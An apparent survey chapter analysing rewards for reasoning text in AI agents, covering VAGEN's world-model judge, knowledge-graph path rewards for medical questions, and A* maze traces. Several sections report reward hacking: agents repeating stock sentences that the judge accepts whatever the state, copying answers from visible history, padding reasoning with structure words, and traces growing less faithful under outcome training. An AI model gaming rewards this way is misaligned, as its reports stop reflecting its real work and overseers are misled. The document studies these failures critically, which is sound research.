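An agent that acts over several turns has to work out where things are now and what its next action will change. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write both down at every turn, with its reasoning in between, before choosing an action.

The experiments used five tasks. In Sokoban, the agent pushes a box onto a target on a six-by-six grid. In FrozenLake, it crosses a smaller grid without falling into holes. In a navigation task, it finds an object in a simulated home, which it sees in first person. In the fourth task, it controls a robot arm, and in the fifth, it writes drawing code that reproduces a picture. The judge is not used in the drawing task because there is no changing world to predict.

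For the other four, the reward at each turn is

turn reward = 0.5 × description score + 0.5 × prediction score + format + task reward

The format reward is 0.5. The task reward is 10 for success and −0.1 for each step that leaves the task unfinished, with smaller bonuses for partial progress in some tasks. A Sokoban episode lasts at most three turns, so the judge can add at most 3 points to it. Success therefore earns far more than good descriptions, whereas in Scene Graph Thinking the judged terms can outweigh the reward for the answer.

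Wang and colleagues first scored the descriptions with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. CLIP missed fine spatial details, so they replaced it with GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model that never sees the image. The simulator describes the true state in words, for example that the box is above the player and in the same column, and the judge checks whether the agent's text agrees. Comparing two texts is easier than recognising an object, which the grounding judge has to do.

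If the simulator knows the true state, the agent could in principle write coordinates and let a program check them. Wang and colleagues mostly kept to prose because it usually worked better when they compared formats without the judge's reward. In Sokoban, the agent succeeded 61 percent of the time with prose, 49 percent with a grid drawn in symbols, and 28 percent with coordinates. In FrozenLake, it succeeded 71 percent of the time with prose, 49 percent with symbols, and 63 percent with coordinates. Coordinates did slightly better than prose only with the robot arm, 94 percent against 91, where the prompt already lists the objects' positions. The model was probably poor at reading exact coordinates off an image. Because a judge could score prose for accuracy, the model could write in the format it handled best.

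### With and without the judge

In VAGEN-Base, the agent writes the same descriptions and predictions but receives no reward for their content. VAGEN-Full adds the judge's reward and also changes how training assigns credit. Both versions use PPO, in which a second network estimates how much reward to expect so that training can reinforce whatever did better than expected. VAGEN-Base adds up the task reward at the end of the episode and assigns credit backwards through every word. VAGEN-Full first estimates how well each turn went, then distributes that credit over the words in the turn.

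Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later reported their own results for both versions in *Beyond Prediction*. They averaged three runs on 128 test cases and included larger Sokoban maps that the agents had not seen in training. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Original, Base | Original, Full | Later study, Base | Later study, Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 61 | 79 | 41 | 52 |
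| Sokoban, larger maps | – | – | 33 | 46 |
| FrozenLake | 71 | 74 | 43 | 54 |
| Navigation | 79 | 81 | 49 | 55 |
| Robot arm | 91 | 97 | 72 | 94 |

The later scores are much lower, which suggests that results depend heavily on details of the set-up, but the Full version did best on every task in both studies. Its advantage was 13 points on the larger Sokoban maps and 11 on maps of the usual size. Because the larger maps differ from those used in training, this result suggests that the Full version had learned something more general than its training layouts.

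These comparisons can't separate the judge's effect from that of the new credit assignment. In *WHAT YOU THINK IS WHAT YOU SEE*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed only the judge's reward from VAGEN-Full. Success in Sokoban fell from 79 to 63 percent, close to the Base version's 61. It fell from 72 to 70 in FrozenLake and from 81 to 79 in navigation, differences that chance could easily produce. The judge therefore seems to account for nearly all of the gain in Sokoban and for little elsewhere. Perhaps Sokoban benefits most because an agent that misjudges where the box is can get it permanently stuck with one bad push.

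The effect also varies between models. In the original study, the Full version raised Sokoban success from 63 to 92 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only from 36 to 39 percent for InternVL3-2B.

As with Visionary-R1's captions, much of the benefit came from the format. Averaged over the five tasks, agents that wrote no reasoning scored 0.28, agents that reasoned freely scored 0.67, and agents that had to describe the present state and make a prediction scored 0.76. Rewarding the content and changing the credit assignment raised this to 0.82. More structure wasn't always better than free reasoning, since agents that described the present state but made no prediction averaged only 0.56 because they failed every robot-arm task.

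### Sentences that fit any state

Wang and colleagues found clear signs of reward hacking in FrozenLake. Early in training, the agent's descriptions were varied and often confused. Later it repeatedly used stock sentences such as "The player will be at the position of the gift" (the gift is the goal). It wrote this sentence in one example where it was true and in another where the player ended up below and to the left of the goal.

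The judge's instructions help explain why this worked. Under the FrozenLake instructions, the judge accepts any prediction as correct if the player has reached the goal. A sentence announcing arrival therefore earns the prediction reward on the last turn of every successful episode, even if the agent hasn't tracked the holes or its own position. As the agent gets better at the task, the sentence is right more often. The Sokoban instructions have a similar exception for a box that is already on its target.

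Repetition alone doesn't prove hacking. The agents' language became shorter and more uniform with or without the judge's reward, and a fixed sentence with the right directions filled in is an efficient way to describe a grid. The problem was worse with the new credit assignment, which made training better at raising whatever score the judge gave. Wang and colleagues conclude that this method helps only if the reasoning reward is hard to game.

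To fix this, they replace the judge's overall verdict with two steps. A language model converts the agent's prose into a list of objects and relations, and a program then compares that list with the true one and calculates F1. Vague sentences score poorly because everything they leave out lowers recall. The language model only translates, and the comparison again follows a rule, much like those used to score written scene graphs.

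The other part is a penalty for repeating wrong answers. The program tracks the agent's most frequent sentences and subtracts 0.1 when a response matches one of them and its F1 is below 0.7. The penalty is small, though. If the description score is the F1 itself, a repeated sentence with an F1 of 0.6 earns 0.3 and loses 0.1, so the agent still scores higher than if it had written something worthless. Wang and colleagues don't report success rates with and without the penalty, so its effect is unknown.

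### Trying to do without the judge

Both follow-up studies also looked for rewards that don't require a judge. Li, Hou and colleagues used a curiosity reward. A small network translates the agent's internal representation of its prediction into the vision system's format for representing images, and the agent receives a larger reward when the translated prediction differs from the image it sees next. This encourages the agent to seek situations it predicts badly, whereas VAGEN's judge rewards correct predictions.

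Rewarding curiosity was not a substitute for the judge's reward. Adding curiosity to VAGEN-Full without the judge's reward raised Sokoban success from 63 to 67 percent, while using both rewards raised it to 85 percent. The combination also did best in FrozenLake and navigation. The 18-point gap probably overstates the judge's contribution, because an agent with curiosity, no judge and the older credit assignment reached 74 percent. This suggests that the new credit assignment works poorly when rewards are scarce.

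Liu, Zhang and colleagues instead had the agent look back after each move. The model receives its own descriptions of the situation before and after the move, and rates how well each possible action would explain the change. The reward is the rating of the action it took minus the highest rating of any alternative. An agent trained without a judge succeeded in 58 percent of Sokoban games and 75 percent of FrozenLake games, compared with 52 and 54 percent for VAGEN-Full in the same study. The method section says this agent had only task and format rewards, but the ablations give the same scores for one that had the looking-back reward. Adding the judge and the new credit assignment raised the Sokoban success rate to 69 percent, and the rate on the larger maps from 46 to 63 percent.

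This reward could also be hacked. When the model could see its earlier actions while rating them, it could copy the answer from its history, and success fell to 39 percent in Sokoban and 40 percent in FrozenLake, slightly below VAGEN-Base. Hiding the history fixed this. Giving the reward too much weight halved Sokoban success to 29 percent, as the agent became good at explaining moves but neglected the puzzle. The same model writes both descriptions, and the reward checks only that the action fits them, so an agent could also learn to describe the new situation in words that reveal the action.

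### What a judge can check, and where it goes wrong

A rule needs a reference to compare with, and the wording usually has to match. The grounding judge needs no reference graph, so it can score an object that no annotator listed. The precision reward that Makarov and colleagues used would count that object as an error. The grounding judge can also accept "smartphone" for a phone and reject "white car" for a red one. VAGEN's judge can recognise that "the box is above the player" and "the player is below the box" mean the same thing. Relevance is even harder to reduce to a rule, because it depends on the question. SpatialThinker approximated it by keeping only the objects that the question mentions, which wouldn't work when the answer is an object the question doesn't name.

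Some of the errors come from the design of the task and would remain even if the judge followed its instructions perfectly. When the judge sees only a crop of one guitar, the crop can't show whether it is the "second guitar" in the picture. The rule against other clear objects in the crop would reject a perfect box around a plate with a cup on it, while a box around only half the plate might pass. The relevance judge has no image, so it can give full marks to an object the model never located.

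Judges also misapply their instructions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), which rewards text agents for predicting what a user or tool will reply, found that a language model judge was unreliable and sometimes gave high scores to meaningless predictions. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged whether an agent had completed a nut-assembly task. Its reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. That judge scored an outcome rather than an intermediate step, but an agent can exploit false positives the same way in both cases.

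Such errors do more harm when the agent can predict them. Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of true descriptions and 10 percent of false ones, and an agent describes its state correctly 80 percent of the time. The judge classifies 94 percent of these descriptions correctly and accepts 78 percent of them. If the agent improves to 90 percent correct, the acceptance rate rises to 86.5 percent, so the agent still earns more reward by improving when errors are random and occur at these rates. Now suppose the judge accepts one particular sentence 90 percent of the time, whatever the state. An honest agent would have to be right more than 94 percent of the time to earn as much reward as an agent that always writes that sentence.

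High accuracy on ordinary text therefore gives little protection, because training steers the model toward responses that the judge wrongly rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software, reports that judges which only read a fixed record often struggle with borderline cases, and that keeping them reliable under prolonged training is still an open problem. In one approach it describes, the judge gathers evidence from the live environment. In another, the reward model is trained on the agent's own current outputs, so it learns from the kind of text it has to score. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how often their judges agreed with people. It would be most useful to measure this agreement on responses from the end of training, after the model has had time to learn what the judge accepts.

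## Rewarding paths through a medical knowledge graph

A program can reward written reasoning without a judge by comparing the prose with a knowledge graph. The nodes of the graph are entities such as diseases and drugs. Each edge is a fact about two entities, written as a triple such as (diabetes mellitus, cause of, gastroparesis). Facts form a path when each one starts from the entity where the previous one ended. If a question comes from a known path, a program can check whether the model's reasoning mentions the entities along it.

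Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, did this with medical questions. Their graph comes from the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of biomedical concepts and relations. They built the questions with a method from *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025), in which a language model turns a path through the graph into a four-option question, usually about a patient. Each training question comes with its path and a worked explanation by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 24,660 training questions use paths of one to three facts. The test set, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions with paths of two to five facts, so part of it tests whether the model can handle longer paths than those in training.

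They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first by supervised fine-tuning on 19,660 of the questions and then with GRPO on the other 5,000. During GRPO, the reward was 0.1 for a right answer and -1 for a wrong one, with a separate path reward for the reasoning.

### What the path reward counts

The path words are the words in the names of the entities on the path. The reward is

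path reward = min(1.2 × share of path words mentioned + 0.3 if at least two are mentioned, 1.5) × repetition factor

The repetition factor is 1 for normal text and lower for text that repeats itself.

Suppose a patient with long-standing diabetes keeps vomiting undigested food, and the question asks which drug would help. The path has two facts, which together contain four path words: diabetes mellitus can cause gastroparesis (slow emptying of the stomach), and metoclopramide treats gastroparesis.

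| Reasoning | Path words | Path reward | Total if answer is right | Total if answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Diabetes has caused gastroparesis, which metoclopramide treats." | 3 of 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| "Gastroparesis has caused diabetes mellitus, which metoclopramide treats." | 4 of 4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| "High blood sugar has damaged the stomach's nerves, so a drug that speeds emptying will help." | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
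| "This is diabetes mellitus." | 2 of 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

The reasoning that gets both facts wrong receives the highest reward, because the formula measures only word overlap, not how the entities are connected. Sound reasoning that uses different words receives no reward. Kansal and Jha intended the two-hit minimum to require two different entities, but the formula counts words, so "diabetes mellitus" seems to satisfy it alone. A model can also match path words by restating the question and going through the options, which here would supply "diabetes" and "metoclopramide".

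In the stricter pseudocode in the appendix of *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, the program extracts triples from the reasoning and verifies them against the path. That would catch the reversed cause and effect. But the formula has no such step, and the description on the project page is "we just compare tokens".

Other researchers do check the connections. *Explore-on-Graph* (2026) bases its path reward on the share of the true path's triples that the reasoning fully matches. *Lung-R1* (2026), a model for diagnosing lung disease, earns one reward for the share of its medical claims that a graph supports and another for relations that run in the right direction. Padding the reasoning with unsupported claims lowers the first reward. Such checks depend on extracting claims from prose correctly, which is harder than matching words. In *Brittleness and Promise*, Khatwani, Cheng and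 colleagues had a language model judge whether a path leads to the correct diagnosis. Kansal and Jha describe this approach as brittle.

Their path reward also doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. In the example, a wrong answer with all the path words earns 0.5 and a right answer with none earns 0.1. A wrong answer should rarely outscore a right one, since it has to lead by more than 1.1 points in path reward. Both responses are probably right, or both wrong, much more often. GRPO compared only two responses per question in these experiments, so in those cases the path reward alone determines which one training reinforces, however small the difference.

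### Gains on longer chains

The 14-billion-parameter model answered 83.6 percent of the test questions correctly after both stages of training. A model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, on all 24,660 questions, scored 76.0 percent. Neither four-fact nor five-fact questions appeared in training, and the gain was 7.5 points on the former and 11.1 points on the latter. Kansal and Jha take the widening gap as a sign that the path reward taught the model to combine facts, and call the reward a "compositional bridge".

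They also checked whether the model had memorised chains. Only 1 percent of the test questions, about 37, contain a run of three facts that also appears in a training question. The model got 78.4 percent of those right, compared with 82.0 percent of the questions that share no facts with the training questions, so memorised chains don't explain the result.

However, this comparison doesn't show that the path reward caused the transfer, because it includes no model rewarded only for right answers. Only one of the two models received any reinforcement learning, which also rewarded right answers. Supervised fine-tuning also updated only a small set of added weights, while GRPO updated the whole network. This difference matters, because when Kansal and Jha restricted GRPO to the added weights, the 8-billion-parameter model reached only 66.8 percent, below its score after supervised training.

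Reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning to longer chains without a knowledge graph. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes experiments with chained arithmetic problems, in which each result feeds into the next. After supervised training that included two-part chains, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts substantially improved performance. When the supervised data contained no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement. Kansal and Jha's supervised data included two- and three-fact questions with worked explanations, so their model had similar preparation, and an outcome reward might have been enough to extend its reasoning to longer chains.

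A five-fact question also probably doesn't require five steps of reasoning. The model scored 89.3 percent on these questions, its best result for any length. If every fact were necessary, accuracy should fall as facts are added, because each one is another chance to make a mistake. The model's lead over supervised training was also similar at all five levels of difficulty, between 7 and 10 points, which looks more like a general improvement than a specific gain in combining facts.

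One sample response illustrates the problem. A 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, needs help with nutrition and muscle mass during chemotherapy, and the right answer concerns the risk of birth defects from anabolic steroids. The path behind the question passes through brain neoplasms and the drug hydroxycarbamide, neither of which appears in the response. Knowing that these steroids can harm a fetus is enough to choose the answer. The reasoning also includes the claim that a 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age", an error that the path reward can't detect.

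### Comparing rewards on the smaller model

Kansal and Jha trained outcome-only versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. In the table, the ordinary outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The version with stronger penalties uses 0.1 and −1, as in the main experiment.

| Reward after supervised training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Path only | 79.3% |
| Ordinary outcome | 79.5% |
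| Outcome with stronger penalties | 79.5% |
| Path and ordinary outcome | 68.0% |
| Path and outcome with stronger penalties | 82.2% |
| All rewards | 55.2% |

The best evidence for the path reward is that adding it to the outcome reward with stronger penalties raised accuracy by 2.7 points. This is about 98 questions, more than chance in the choice of test questions would easily produce. But adding it to the ordinary outcome reward lowered accuracy by 11.4 points. Kansal and Jha explain that ordinary rewards can be unstable when combined with the path reward, and that stronger penalties encourage the model to try other ways to reach the right answer.

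GRPO's formula makes this explanation hard to accept. Only differences in reward between responses matter, and a right answer beats a wrong one by 1 point under the ordinary reward and by 1.1 points with the stronger penalties. With two responses per question, dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between 1 and 1.1. The two schemes therefore favor the same response unless a wrong answer's path reward exceeds a right one's by between 1 and 1.1 points. This is consistent with the two outcome-only versions scoring almost the same, but it doesn't explain why the two versions with a path reward ended up 14 points apart.

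Either those two runs differed in some other way, such as the weights on the rewards, or results vary greatly from one run to the next. Kansal and Jha give a single figure for each version, so we can't tell which. If results vary that much, a difference of 2.7 points is weak evidence.

With the path reward alone, and no credit for right answers, the model gained 8.4 points, almost exactly as much as with an outcome reward. Kansal and Jha conclude that the graph is a sufficient guide to better reasoning. But the path may reveal the answer, since its last entity often appears in the correct option or is closely related to it. The two rewards may also have produced similar gains because of something they have in common, such as more practice at finishing a response in the required format or the freedom to update the whole network.

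Without prior supervised training, the path reward did worse. All these versions also received the ordinary outcome reward. The untrained model scored 65.0 percent.

| Training questions | Outcome only | Outcome and path |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.4% | 67.5% |
| 10,000 | 67.6% | 64.2% |
| 24,660 | 70.2% | 68.4% |

Adding the path reward lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points at every data size. None of these models matched the accuracy of models trained only with supervision. Kansal and Jha infer that a model has to learn the facts before it can learn to combine them. That fits the low scores overall, but it doesn't explain why rewarding a model for mentioning the right facts would lower its accuracy.

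More broadly, they think supervised training supplies knowledge and the path reward teaches composition. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) build on this idea, arguing that explicit structures such as knowledge graphs can give small models a depth of reasoning that larger scale alone doesn't provide. A more cautious reading of the experiments is that reinforcement learning after supervised training helped considerably, and the path reward may have added a few points of accuracy to one small model. The path reward's effect on longer chains is unknown because the comparison of rewards gives only overall accuracy.

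### Shuffled options

Kansal and Jha also tested whether the larger model relied on the order of the options by rearranging the wrong ones and leaving the correct one in place. This lowered accuracy by 1.04 points for the model with supervised training alone and by 1.17 points for the model trained in both stages, so neither depended much on the order of the wrong options.

The test doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of training, since both models passed it about equally well. It also doesn't rule out most shortcuts. A model that favors the longest option, or relies on a familiar pairing of symptom and drug, would choose the same text whatever order the options were in. A preference for a particular letter could also go undetected, because the correct option keeps its letter.

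*Repair Before Reinforce* (Fonseka and Jha, 2026) used a stricter version of the test that shuffled all four options. On average, accuracy changed by less than one point for each model, including one with no medical training. Qwen3-14B was apparently robust to shuffling from the start, so passing the test is weak evidence about the effect of the path reward.

### A reward for words like "therefore"

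Kansal and Jha also tried a reward meant to measure the quality of the model's thinking. Half of it depended on whether the reasoning was longer than 20 characters, 30 percent on how often the model used words such as "first", "then", "therefore" and "finally", and 20 percent on numbered lists. A penalty discouraged repetition.

A model could earn most of this reward by writing "1. First, consider the patient. 2. Then consider the options. Therefore, finally, B." The text looks organised but contains no medicine. The reward favours appearance, and Kansal and Jha report that it often led to reward hacking, with reasoning that didn't help the model answer. They left this reward out of the final method.

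It may have contributed to the drop to 55.2 percent, almost 10 points below the untrained model, when they combined all the rewards. But that version also rewarded similarity to Gemini's explanations and used the combination of path and ordinary outcome rewards that had already done badly. Without supervised training first, the model with all the rewards scored 68.4 percent, slightly above the untrained model.

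The path reward is harder to earn without medical knowledge than the thinking-quality reward, because the rewarded words change with each question and some don't appear in the question. But both rewards give credit for a word even if the sentence containing it is false.

More sophisticated scores can fail in a similar way. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) describes training a model on medical questions while a second model scored each step of its reasoning. When the reward was the average of these scores, it rose almost to its maximum while accuracy fell. Using the lowest score instead prevented this, because high-scoring steps could no longer make up for a low-scoring one.

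### Follow-up studies

Three follow-ups, all from Princeton, where Kansal and Jha work, used the method with other knowledge graphs. In *One Hop Closer to Chemistry Superintelligence*, Behl (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions with one or two facts and tested it on three-fact questions. Supervised training raised accuracy from 38.8 to 52.1 percent, and GRPO with outcome and path rewards raised it to 70.4 percent. The gain on longer chains is large, but here too the comparison is with supervised training, so either reward could be responsible.

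Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, changed the reward in ways that address some of its weaknesses. They added correctness gating and capped the path reward at 0.8 points, while a right answer earned 2 points more than a wrong one. They also penalized very long responses, because models commonly learn to write longer and longer responses until they happen to include the path words. After supervised training on one- and two-fact questions, GRPO on two-fact questions raised average accuracy on chains of three to five facts from 87.3 to 89.5 percent. The gain was largest on five-fact questions, at 3.2 percentage points, or 32 of 1,000 questions.

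The paper presents one response as an example of reasoning along its path, from nerve cells called local interneurons to the cerebellum and on to movement. But the response mentions neither the interneurons nor the cerebellum. It notes that the mice in the question have trouble with fine movements and reasonably rules out the other options because the animals' reflexes and muscle tone are normal. It reaches the right answer without stating the chain of facts in the path.

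Fonseka and Jha, again working in medicine, used questions about diabetes and gastroparesis and also added correctness gating. They trained on one- and two-fact questions and tested on chains of three to five facts, with 8,000 questions of each length. Accuracy fell as chains grew longer, the opposite of the pattern on ICD-Bench. Their best model for gastroparesis scored 98.7, 96.2 and 93.4 percent on three-, four- and five-fact questions from one of their two test sets.

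In their main comparison, GRPO added only 0.1 to 1.2 points to supervised training. They then looked for single facts that the supervised model still got wrong, trained it further on them, and removed faulty facts and questions from the set they used to check it. GRPO added 1.3 to 3.3 points when it started from these repaired models. High scores left little room for larger gains, but the result suggests that knowing the individual facts matters a good deal for answering questions about longer chains. Neither Fonseka and Jha nor Stephen and Jha trained a version with the outcome reward alone.

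## Training on correct and incorrect search traces in mazes

The path reward in medicine counts words because a program can't easily check whether a sentence about a patient is true, but a program can check every step of a maze search. Search algorithms such as A\* can print a trace, which lists each cell they considered on the way to the goal. A program can replay the trace to see whether every step was legal, and can check the final path separately. Researchers can therefore measure how often a model finds the right path after writing a faulty trace, and can train models on traces they know to be right or wrong.

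### A search on six cells

A\* keeps a list of cells it could visit next, called the open list, with two costs for each. The cost g is the number of steps from the start to that cell. The cost h is an estimate of the steps still to go, which in a grid is usually the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A\* repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest g + h, marks it as closed, and adds its free neighbors to the open list. When it closes the goal, it has found a shortest path.

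Here is a grid with a start (S), a goal (G) and one wall (#), followed by a valid trace:

```
y=1    .    #    G
y=0    .    S    .
      x=0  x=1  x=2

create 1 0 c0 c2
close  1 0 c0 c2
create 0 0 c1 c3
create 2 0 c1 c1
close  2 0 c1 c1
create 2 1 c2 c0
close  2 1 c2 c0
plan: right, up
```

Each line gives a cell's coordinates and then its g and h. After closing the start, A\* opens the cells to its left and right. The right cell has the lower total (g + h), 2 compared with 4, so A\* closes it and finds the goal just above it.

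In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained models to write traces in this format before the path. Most of these models outperformed models trained on paths alone, especially with 100,000 training examples or fewer.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that checks such traces. It rejects a trace if a line is malformed, or if the search enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't next to the last one closed, or closes a cell that it never opened or had already closed. It also rejects a trace that never closes the goal or that ends with a different path from the one the search found. In the example, changing the fifth line to "close 0 1 c2 c2" would make the trace invalid, because the search never opened that cell.

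These rules don't require the search to close the cell with the lowest total, as A\* does, so a "valid" trace is a legal search but not necessarily one that A\* would produce. For example, a trace that closed the left cell before the right one would pass.

### Correct traces, swapped traces and no traces

Valmeekam and colleagues trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch, so any ability to solve mazes came from the experiment. The mazes were 30 by 30 cells. Some models trained on 500,000 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes with no loops and so only one route between any two cells. Others trained on 500,000 mazes with walls placed at random over 30 to 50 percent of the grid, which can contain loops.

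For each type of maze, one model learned from correct traces and another from swapped ones. The swapped data kept every maze and its correct path but paired them with the trace from a different maze. For Wilson mazes, a third model learned from paths alone.

The table shows the percentage of correct paths each trained model produced on 1,000 test mazes of each type. Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while Drunkard mazes look like caves. A path is correct if it is legal and reaches the goal, even if it isn't the shortest. The figures in brackets give the percentage of correct paths that followed a valid trace, which was always zero for models trained on swapped traces.

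| Test mazes | Wilson, paths only | Wilson, correct traces | Wilson, swapped traces | Random walls, correct traces | Random walls, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 |
| Drunkard | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 |
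| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 |

Swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0 to 83.3 percent, slightly more than correct traces did. The theory of learning from traces doesn't predict this. In the analysis by Altabaa and colleagues, traces help by exposing wrong rules, and can do harm when no rule reproduces them. No rule can produce a swapped trace from the maze it is paired with. The improvement in accuracy may come from the extra computation that a long output allows, or from practice at writing sequences of neighboring cells. The study didn't train a model on meaningless filler of the same length, which would have helped separate these explanations.

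For models trained on random-wall mazes, swapped traces beat correct ones by about 33 points on both random-wall and Drunkard mazes. When Valmeekam and colleagues retrained both models from different starting weights, the swapped-trace model did better on all five types of maze, by 5 to 22 points. Shuffling the traces differently made little difference. The researchers report no such repeats for the Wilson models, so the 11.7 percent on Drunkard mazes comes from a single run.

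They also mixed the two kinds of trace, using 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy was high when the traces were all correct or all swapped, and lower when they were mixed. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. But mixing creates its own problem, because a model that bases its path on the trace will be right after a correct trace and wrong after a swapped one. It therefore can't settle on either using the trace or ignoring it.

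### How closely right paths follow valid traces

For the models trained on correct traces, valid traces and right paths are strongly connected in Valmeekam and colleagues' own figures, although they report a "pronounced lack of correlation" between the two. An appendix classifies responses from all five test sets by their first error. Combined with the accuracies above, this implies that about 97 percent of valid traces came with a right path. After an invalid trace, the path was right only 3 or 4 percent of the time for the Wilson model and 10 percent for the random-wall model.

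The 97 percent is high largely by definition, because the checker requires the path to match the search. The low figures for invalid traces are more informative, but they don't prove that bad traces caused the wrong paths. A difficult maze could cause errors in both the trace and the path, and many of the invalid traces were malformed text that may not have led to a readable path.

This suggests another reason why swapped traces did so well. One mistake in a trace thousands of tokens long can make a model fail if it bases its path on the trace, but not if it ignores the trace. In the random-wall experiment, 31.1 percent of responses were malformed after training on correct traces, compared with 4.5 percent after training on swapped ones. This 27-point difference is larger than the average accuracy gap of 17 points. The model trained on correct traces may have done worse partly because it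 depended on its traces. Editing them would test this directly.

The connection between trace and path weakened on larger searches. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose correct traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long.

| Length of the correct trace | Right paths | Right paths with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 | 67.8% | 87.9% |
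| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

A\* works the same way on a search of any length, so this model had not fully learned the algorithm. The Wilson model also failed on very easy problems of an unfamiliar kind. It solved only 5 of 100 grids where the start and goal were in open space, and it often kept writing until it hit its 32,000-token limit. The length of its traces closely tracked the length of A\*'s traces on Wilson mazes (a rank correlation of 0.98), but not on random-wall mazes (0.02). Training on correct traces taught the model to imitate A\* on familiar mazes, but not to search reliably on other kinds of problems.

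### What reinforcement learning did to the traces

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the same models with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes, rewarding right paths and ignoring the traces. The table shows results before and after this training. (The starting validity figures for the Wilson model differ slightly from those above because the paper's tables disagree.)

| Earlier training | Test mazes | Right paths | Right paths with a valid trace |
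|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | Wilson | 79.9 → 89.6% | 97.1 → 98.2% |
| Wilson, correct traces | Depth-first | 54.0 → 62.4% | 87.4 → 92.9% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | Wilson | 83.3 → 99.5% | 0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | Depth-first | 52.6 → 81.9% | 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | Random walls | 56.2 → 89.1% | 81.1 → 43.4% |
| Random walls, correct traces | Drunkard | 62.1 → 91.2% | 85.2 → 45.7% |
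| Random walls, swapped traces | Random walls | 89.1 → 98.5% | 0% |

GRPO raised accuracy in every case, but trace validity rose slightly for one model trained on correct traces and fell by about half for the other. On random-wall mazes, the share of all responses with both a correct path and a valid trace fell from 45.6 to 38.7 percent, so GRPO replaced some valid traces with invalid ones as well as adding correct paths with invalid traces.

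The kind of error also changed. Across the five test sets, malformed traces from the random-wall model fell from 31.1 to 21.7 percent of responses, while traces that closed a cell the search had never opened rose from 18.0 to 40.2 percent. The model seems to have become better at producing a complete response but worse at recording its steps accurately, and an outcome reward does nothing to discourage inaccurate steps.

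Valmeekam and colleagues don't explain why the Wilson model behaved differently. The reason may be that nearly all of its correct paths already followed valid traces, so reinforcing correct paths also reinforced valid traces. The models trained on mixtures partly support this. GRPO raised validity on Wilson mazes from 84.9 to 91.9 percent in the model trained with a quarter of its traces swapped, but lowered it from 30.3 to 13.2 percent in the model trained with three quarters swapped. The model with three quarters swapped ended with the higher accuracy, 91.2 percent against 82.5.

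### A pretrained model and ordinary language

A model trained only on mazes learns the words in its traces only from mazes. To test whether a pretrained language model would behave the same way, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with traces written in sentences such as "Closing Node with coordinates (8,8)". The table again shows the percentage of correct paths, with trace validity in brackets.

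| Test mazes | No fine-tuning | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 1.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 (100.0) | 98.0 |
| Kruskal | 1.5 | 98.5 | 99.9 (100.0) | 98.2 |
| Depth-first | 1.3 | 78.2 | 99.3 (100.0) | 76.6 |
| Drunkard | 14.5 | 61.5 | 53.4 (33.7) | 38.1 |
| Random walls | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 (6.6) | 0.7 |

They take these preliminary results as a sign that their findings can extend to pretrained models, because the model trained on swapped traces greatly outperformed the untrained model. But training on paths alone did better than training on swapped traces on four of the five maze types, so the swapped traces added almost nothing, and they considerably hurt performance on Drunkard mazes.

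Correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes from 78.2 to 99.3 percent, and every right path there followed a valid trace. They also beat swapped traces on all five maze types, the opposite of what happened with random walls in the small models. But they lowered accuracy on Drunkard mazes by 8 points compared with paths alone. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have practiced on mazes before and needed only to learn the answer format. That would explain the high scores without traces, but not why correct traces helped so much more than swapped ones on depth-first mazes.

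### Should we call it reasoning?

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) use the maze results in a broader argument against describing the text a model writes before its answer as thinking. They object that this description encourages people to trust answers for bad reasons. One of their examples is the "aha" that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes partway through a problem. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but when the model writes it, the network stays the same and its input grows by one token.

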